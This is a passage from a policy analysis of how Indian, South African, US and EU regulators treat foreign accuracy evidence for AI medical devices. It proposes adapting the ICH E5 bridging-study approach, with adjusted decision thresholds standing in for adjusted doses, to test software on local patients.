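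The document is less strict about new accuracy tests. Foreign evidence "may be supplemented" with validation in representative Indian populations. The document is also labelled as being for public awareness only, and CDSCO describes it as reflecting current practice, not introducing a new control. A company could therefore offer an argument instead of Indian data, and an official who found the argument weak would still have to take rule 36(3) into account. A test on stored Indian X-rays would be a sensible compromise, and the BODH platform would be an obvious place to run it.

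### South Africa

In *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (26 September 2025), South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, asks whether a device trained on data from outside the country performs "equally well on local populations". It expects independent test data, representative patients and, where applicable, subgroup results. A company must justify any gaps in its data and reduce the resulting risk, for example through warnings on the label or further checks after launch.

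SAHPRA does not specify how many South African patients a company should test or how much loss of accuracy it would accept. When it issued the requirements, it had not yet started registering individual devices. A company instead needs an establishment licence and lists its devices in the application.

For devices in the two higher risk classes, SAHPRA also requires approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by WHO. The pneumonia software would probably be in one of these classes, and its FDA clearance would meet the requirement. Taken literally, the requirement would apply even to software that a South African company had trained and tested entirely on South African patients. However, SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025), a draft from that November, provides for a full evaluation of devices with no prior approval, so there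 may be another route.

SAHPRA's requirements would be harder to meet for a language-model adviser like Penda's. SAHPRA treats a general model as a medical device once someone adapts it to a specific medical purpose, even if only through written instructions. The company that adapts the model then needs to document it, but the model's maker usually keeps the training data secret. SAHPRA saw no evidence that any supplier had done this. It invites companies that cannot meet a standard requirement to ask whether the best available information is enough.

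| | What the company should show about local patients | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Test data that represent American patients, with subgroup results | Draft from January 2025, not binding |
| European Union | Data suited to the setting where hospitals will use the device | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| India | Why foreign evidence applies to Indian clinics | Guidance from July 2026, alongside a rule that waives clinical investigation |
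| South Africa | Whether the device works equally well on local populations | Regulator's requirements from September 2025, before product registration |

None of these provisions requires a hospital to measure a device's accuracy on its own patients.

### Approvals that rest on other approvals

India and South Africa both use regulatory reliance, in which one agency gives significant weight to another's assessment when making its own decision. The draft guideline from SAHPRA, South Africa's regulator, describes four forms. An agency can read only part of the file, accept the other agency's decision outright, share the work of assessment, or verify that the product is the same one the other agency assessed. SAHPRA published the final version, *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026), on 25 February.

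Small agencies can hardly manage without reliance on other regulators' reviews. The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. If each took one specialist two weeks to review, a team of five would need more than ten years to finish. Much of that work would also be wasted, because a check of the software's code or cybersecurity should give the same result in every country.

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports reliance as a general principle. WHO wants national agencies to focus on work that others cannot do for them, such as monitoring products in use and overseeing local distribution. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published a playbook (IMDRF, 2026) to help agencies set up reliance programmes.

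Reliance works well for facts that stay the same when a device crosses a border, but the device's accuracy may change. Verification, for example, is a good way to catch a counterfeit or altered product, but it cannot detect population shift, because the product is identical.

The United States, India and South Africa could all permit the pneumonia software based on data from the same 300 American patients. A health ministry in a fourth country might assume that three approvals meant three separate tests. If its own regulator then relied on one of those decisions, the software would gain a fourth approval without being tested on any new patients.

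An agency can rely on another regulator's review and still ask for local evidence. Under SAHPRA's principles, it remains responsible for its own decision. If it reads only part of the file, it can concentrate on what is new in its own market. For example, it could accept the FDA's work on everything except accuracy and ask the company for one local accuracy test.

WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) supports asking for such a test by recommending external validation on data that represent the population and setting where a system will be used. An agency can also choose whose work to rely on. WHO's review of tuberculosis software used X-rays from five world regions, which makes it a better basis for an African agency's decision than an American regulatory file.

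### Bridging studies for medicines

Medicines regulators have had a procedure for this problem since 1998. The guideline *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (E5) helps them decide when trials from one region are good enough for another. It comes from ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

The regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards. It then considers whether the drug is likely to act differently in the new region. The reasons could be intrinsic to patients, such as genes, body weight and kidney function, or extrinsic, such as diet, medical practice and the way researchers run trials. A drug is less sensitive to these differences if it has a wide margin between its effective and harmful doses, and more sensitive if the body clears it through a single enzyme that is more active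 in some populations than in others.

If the drug is not very sensitive and medical practice is similar in the two regions, the company may not need a new study. If there is real doubt, the regulator can ask for a bridging study, which is done in the new region to find out whether the foreign results apply there. Sometimes this study only needs to measure the drug's effect on the body, such as a change in blood pressure. If medical practice differs or the type of drug is unfamiliar, the company may need a controlled trial. When patients respond in the same way but at a different dose, the regulator can adjust the dose and still use the foreign trials.

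Much of this would work for software, with the threshold adjusted instead of the dose. Suppose the pneumonia software catches 90% of cases in the United States but only 75% in an Indian hospital. If a lower threshold restores the 90% without too many false alarms, the company can keep the model and change the instructions. If the software can no longer rank patients, as happened to the Oxford model in Hanoi, no threshold will help and the American results do not apply.

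A software bridging study could also be much cheaper than one for a drug. With stored X-rays from 100 people with confirmed pneumonia and 100 without, the company could measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points, and nobody would have to take an untested treatment. E5 also assigns the work to the company that wants to sell the product, which is a reasonable model for countries whose hospitals cannot afford to do it.

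### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same while it is on sale, but software changes. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers plans that describe a device's future changes. Once the agency has approved a plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This is reasonable in the United States, where the FDA has seen the plan, but a country that relied on the original clearance could end up with a version that its own regulator has never considered.

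In South Africa, SAHPRA had no formal system for such plans in September 2025. It advised companies to fix the version at approval and to notify it of significant changes. In India, a company needs CDSCO's approval for a major change to an imported device, but under rule 38 the change counts as approved if CDSCO does not reply within 60 days. The 2026 guidance treats "performance re-tuning within validated ranges" as a minor change, which needs only a notification. It does not require the company to have validated those ranges on Indian patients.

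Equipment and workflow are a further difficulty because they can differ between hospitals in the same region. E5 takes medical practice into account, but it treats a whole region as the unit, which makes sense when the main concern is how people's bodies handle a drug. Software can perform very differently at two hospitals in the same region, as Epic's sepsis model did. A bridging study at a teaching hospital in Delhi could therefore satisfy a regulator and still poorly predict how the model would perform at a district hospital with a portable X-ray machine.

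Doctors also get less feedback from software than from many drugs. If a blood pressure drug works badly in a new population, doctors can see this in their patients' readings and change the dose, but they seldom learn that software has wrongly cleared an X-ray.

A regulator that borrowed from E5 would have to tie each bridging study to a software version and a type of clinic, and decide which changes to either would require a new study.
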